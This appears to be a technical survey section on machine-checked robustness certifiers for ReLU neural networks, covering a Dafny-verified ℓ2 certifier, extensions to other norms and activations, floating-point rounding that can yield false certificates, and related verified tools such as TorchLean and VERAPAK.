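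Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a machine-checked certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases, under ℓ2 perturbations. They do not work out other norms or activations, but the structure of their proof shows what each would require.

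### The verified program

The program has two stages. The first runs once per network and computes a bound L_ij on how fast the difference between scores i and j can change. L_ij is the product of the spectral norm bounds for all layers except the last, times the ℓ2 norm of the difference between rows i and j of the last weight matrix. The second stage takes a score vector, a radius ε and these bounds. It certifies the prediction y if the score of y exceeds the score of every other class j by more than ε · L_yj.

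Dafny verifies that if the second stage certifies a score vector, then every input that produces those scores keeps its predicted class under all perturbations of length at most ε. This requires ε to be strictly less than the certified radius. Brau and colleagues print their general certificate so that it also covers perturbations exactly as long as the radius, and a proof checker would reject that version because scores can tie at that distance. For scores (−x, x) at x = 1, their formula gives a radius of 1, but at x = 0 the scores are equal, and a program that picks the first of two tied classes changes its prediction.

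| Network | Hidden layers | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time for the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 12 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Certifying each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds. On the same networks, the verified program's certified accuracies were at most 0.22 percentage points below those of the unverified GloRo certifier. The CIFAR-10 figure is low because of the type of network. LipNeXt, which the verified program cannot handle, reaches 81.7% at the same radius.

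Tobler and colleagues also found three faults in the GloRo implementation. It could underestimate the norms of matrices with small weights, it certified outputs in which all scores were equal, and rounding could reduce a Lipschitz bound to zero. They used the first fault to make an ordinary MNIST network appear to have 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The close agreement on the three networks in the table suggests that these faults have little effect on networks that were not designed to exploit them.

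### Five proof obligations

The proof of the Dafny program rests on five facts:

1. ReLU never expands distances. Dafny needs |relu(a) − relu(b)| ≤ |a − b| for single numbers, and the fact that shrinking every coordinate of a vector cannot increase its length.
2. Layer bounds multiply. If r bounds a score difference for the later layers and s bounds the norm of the preceding matrix, then rs bounds the score difference for the longer network. Induction extends this to the whole network.
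3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the last layer, because a score difference is the inner product of a row difference with the last hidden vector.
4. Gram iteration never underestimates the spectral norm. To keep the fractions short, the program truncates every entry to 16 decimal places after each step and adds a bound on the discarded part.
5. The program rounds square roots upwards.

For the square root of x, the program starts with a number r that is at least √x and repeatedly replaces it with (r + x/r)/2. The new value is never below √x, because it exceeds √x by (r − √x)²/(2r), so the program can safely stop at any step. It stops when r changes by at most 10⁻¹¹, which makes very small bounds loose. For a tiny network with a true bound of about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸, the program returned 7.3 × 10⁻¹². The GloRo implementation returned zero for the same network, so it certified every input.

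Tobler and colleagues assume three standard facts without proving them in Dafny: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the identity ‖AᵀA‖ = ‖A‖² for spectral norms, and the bound of the spectral norm by the Frobenius norm. Cauchy–Schwarz is enough to derive what the proof needs from the other two. It gives ‖A‖² ≤ ‖AᵀA‖, the half of the identity that the proof needs, as shown in the section on matrix norms. Applying it to each row of A gives the Frobenius bound.

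### Changing the activation

The certifier receives scores that the network has already computed, so it never evaluates the activation, and ReLU appears only in the specification. Supporting another coordinatewise activation with Lipschitz constant 1 therefore requires changing the specification and the first lemma, but not the program. For the absolute value, leaky ReLU or an N-activation, the proof of that lemma is a short case analysis.

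Tanh takes more work because Dafny has no built-in exponential function. One option is to declare an unspecified function T and assume only that

0 ≤ T(b) − T(a) ≤ b − a whenever a ≤ b.

This assumption cannot introduce a contradiction, since a constant function satisfies it. The remaining step is to show that tanh satisfies it too, which takes one line of calculus outside the proof checker. For GELU, the program must also multiply its bound at every hidden layer by a rational number, such as 1.13, that is no smaller than GELU's Lipschitz constant.

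MaxMin sorts pairs of coordinates, so its lemma has to compare pairs rather than single coordinates. If (a, b) and (c, d) are in the same order, sorting leaves the distance between them unchanged. If a ≥ b and c < d, sorting changes the squared distance by 2(a − b)(c − d), which is never positive. The rest of the proof stays the same.

### Changing the norm

Only the ℓ2 column in the next table describes an existing proof. The other columns follow from the norm formulas in earlier sections. In the last column, q is the dual exponent of p, and the certifier changes to ℓ∞ after the first layer.

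| | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Other rational p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer bound | Gram iteration | Largest absolute row sum | Largest absolute column sum | Largest ℓq norm of a row, then absolute row sums |
| Row difference in the last layer | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Largest absolute entry | ℓ1 norm |
| Main inequality | Cauchy–Schwarz | Triangle | Triangle | Hölder, then triangle |
| Roots | Square roots | None | None | Roots of integer order |

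The ℓ∞ proof is much simpler than the ℓ2 proof. It needs none of the three assumed facts, because Dafny can prove the triangle inequality for finite sums by induction. Rational arithmetic gives the row sums exactly. For the CIFAR-10 network, the program would read about 1.8 million weights once, whereas Gram iteration on the first layer alone multiplies more than 160 billion pairs of fractions. The ℓ∞ product bound can still be loose.

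ℓ∞-distance networks would be easier still to verify. They have no layer norms to compute, so the first stage disappears and the second only checks that the margin exceeds 2ε.

For general p, the program has to bound other roots from above. At p = 4, for example, q is 4/3, so the norm of a row requires cube roots and a fourth root. The square-root method generalises to

r ← ((k − 1)r + x/r^(k−1))/k,

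which never falls below the k-th root of x, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. An irrational p needs no separate proof. Since ‖δ‖p never increases with p, a certificate for a slightly larger rational exponent also holds for p at the same radius.

A certifier that works in ℓp throughout cannot use Gram iteration, because the identity behind it fails when p ≠ 2. The absolute-value bound from the section on matrix norms is a good replacement, since an unverified program can supply its vector z. The verified program would need to round roots upward when checking the bound.

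### Biases and convolutions

Tobler and colleagues list biases and convolutions among the features their program does not support. They expect biases to be easy to add, since only the network's specification has to change and the Lipschitz bounds stay the same.

Convolutions are harder to handle in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. Written as a matrix, a convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32-by-32 image has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. That is 21 times the width of the CIFAR-10 input, so each Gram step would take nearly 10,000 times as many multiplications as it would at the input's width. A Fourier transform avoids the large matrix but introduces sines and cosines that the program would have to bound. In ℓ∞, the kernel sums from the previous section are enough, even with zero padding.

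### Floating-point networks

The Dafny proof treats the network as a function of real numbers, but a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that it can produce false certificates.

For each of the three networks, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs for which the verified program issued a certificate but the network, running in 32-bit floating point (float32), changed its prediction within the certified radius. These radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search around the certified test images found no failures. Murray then gave each network large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic but amplify rounding errors. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the search found false certificates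 for 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images. The risk is therefore small for ordinary networks, but an adversary who supplies the weights can cause false certificates.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem. Rounding can move the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network is not a Lipschitz function. Murray keeps the exact network's constant and subtracts two rounding terms. The certificate requires

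margin − Lε − E(x) − E(ball) > 0

for every rival class, with L the constant for that pair of scores. E(x) covers rounding in the observed margin, and E(ball) covers rounding at any perturbed input.

The rounding errors accumulate layer by layer. Let u be the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. Suppose the n inputs to a layer have Euclidean length at most r in exact arithmetic and already deviate from their exact values by at most D. If the activation has Lipschitz constant 1 and nu is small, the new deviation is at most about

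‖W‖₂ D + nu ‖ |W| ‖₂ r,

plus small terms for biases and numbers close to zero. A separate check rules out overflow.

| Network | Certified accuracy, rounding ignored | Rounding included | With float64 measurements | Time for the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 5.5 s |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 19.5 s |
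| EMNIST (handwritten characters, 62 classes) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 18.4 s |

For the fourth column, Murray also ran each network in the more precise float64 format and replaced some of the worst-case estimates with measured deviations and activation sizes. The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same hidden layers, but the CIFAR-10 network loses far more to rounding. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST.

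Murray reduced the CIFAR-10 norm computation from 19 hours to under 20 seconds by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a bound on its rounding errors. The result differs from the exact-fraction version by less than one part in ten billion per layer.

Including rounding errors affected the Lipschitz method much less than ERAN, a verifier that bounds every unit separately. ERAN's certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray undercounted its rounding errors and tested it on a smaller set of perturbations. The Lipschitz method adds its rounding terms once, at the margin, while ERAN's corrections compound throughout the analysis. Neither method certified anything in float16.

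Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq but wrote the certifier as about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier but assumed that the network computes in exact arithmetic. Murray leaves a verified certifier for floating-point networks to future work.

Floating-point execution also restricts the choice of activation. Murray's theorem requires the activation to be coordinatewise and Lipschitz, map zero to zero, and introduce no rounding. ReLU, the absolute value and hard tanh (which clips its input to an interval) qualify, but tanh and the sigmoid do not. If a library computes tanh to within η, a layer of m units should add at most √m · η to the ℓ2 deviation, or η to the ℓ∞ deviation. MaxMin only compares numbers, so it introduces no rounding. The theorem excludes it because it is not coordinatewise, but the proof appears to need only properties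 that MaxMin has.

Murray names an ℓ∞ certificate as future work. It should be simpler for two reasons. W and |W| have the same ∞-norm, so one calculation replaces two. Pixel values between 0 and 1 also keep an image's ℓ∞ norm at or below 1, which is at most 32 times a radius of 8/255. This ratio is close to the one for EMNIST, so rounding may have little effect, although large row sums could offset the advantage. In a distance neuron, taking the maximum introduces no rounding error, so new error comes only from a subtraction and the addition of b, whatever the width.

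### Other machine-checked tools

Other recent verified tools do not use Lipschitz bounds. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny to verify the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides an input region into smaller boxes. It proves that the boxes cover the region without overlapping and that the process terminates. The proof also assumes real numbers, while VERAPAK runs in floating-point Python. Testing with 100,000 generated cases per function found no violations, but the tests allowed relative errors of 10⁻⁴, so they could miss small gaps between boxes.

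*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses one definition of a network in Lean for both execution and verification. It checks interval and CROWN-style certificates and models 32-bit arithmetic explicitly. For functions such as the exponential, it can take rigorous bounds from external libraries, which would also help with tanh and GELU. The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

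Verifying a checker is often easier than verifying a solver. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used the theorem prover Imandra to build a checker for proofs produced by the network verifier Marabou, so errors in Marabou's search cannot lead to a false result. The Dafny certifier could use semidefinite bounds in the same way, because its second stage accepts any valid L_ij. An unverified solver would compute ρ and the multipliers T for each score difference, and a verified program would confirm that M ⪯ 0 by exact elimination on fractions. The program's correctness proof would need the activation's slope restriction as well as its Lipschitz constant.
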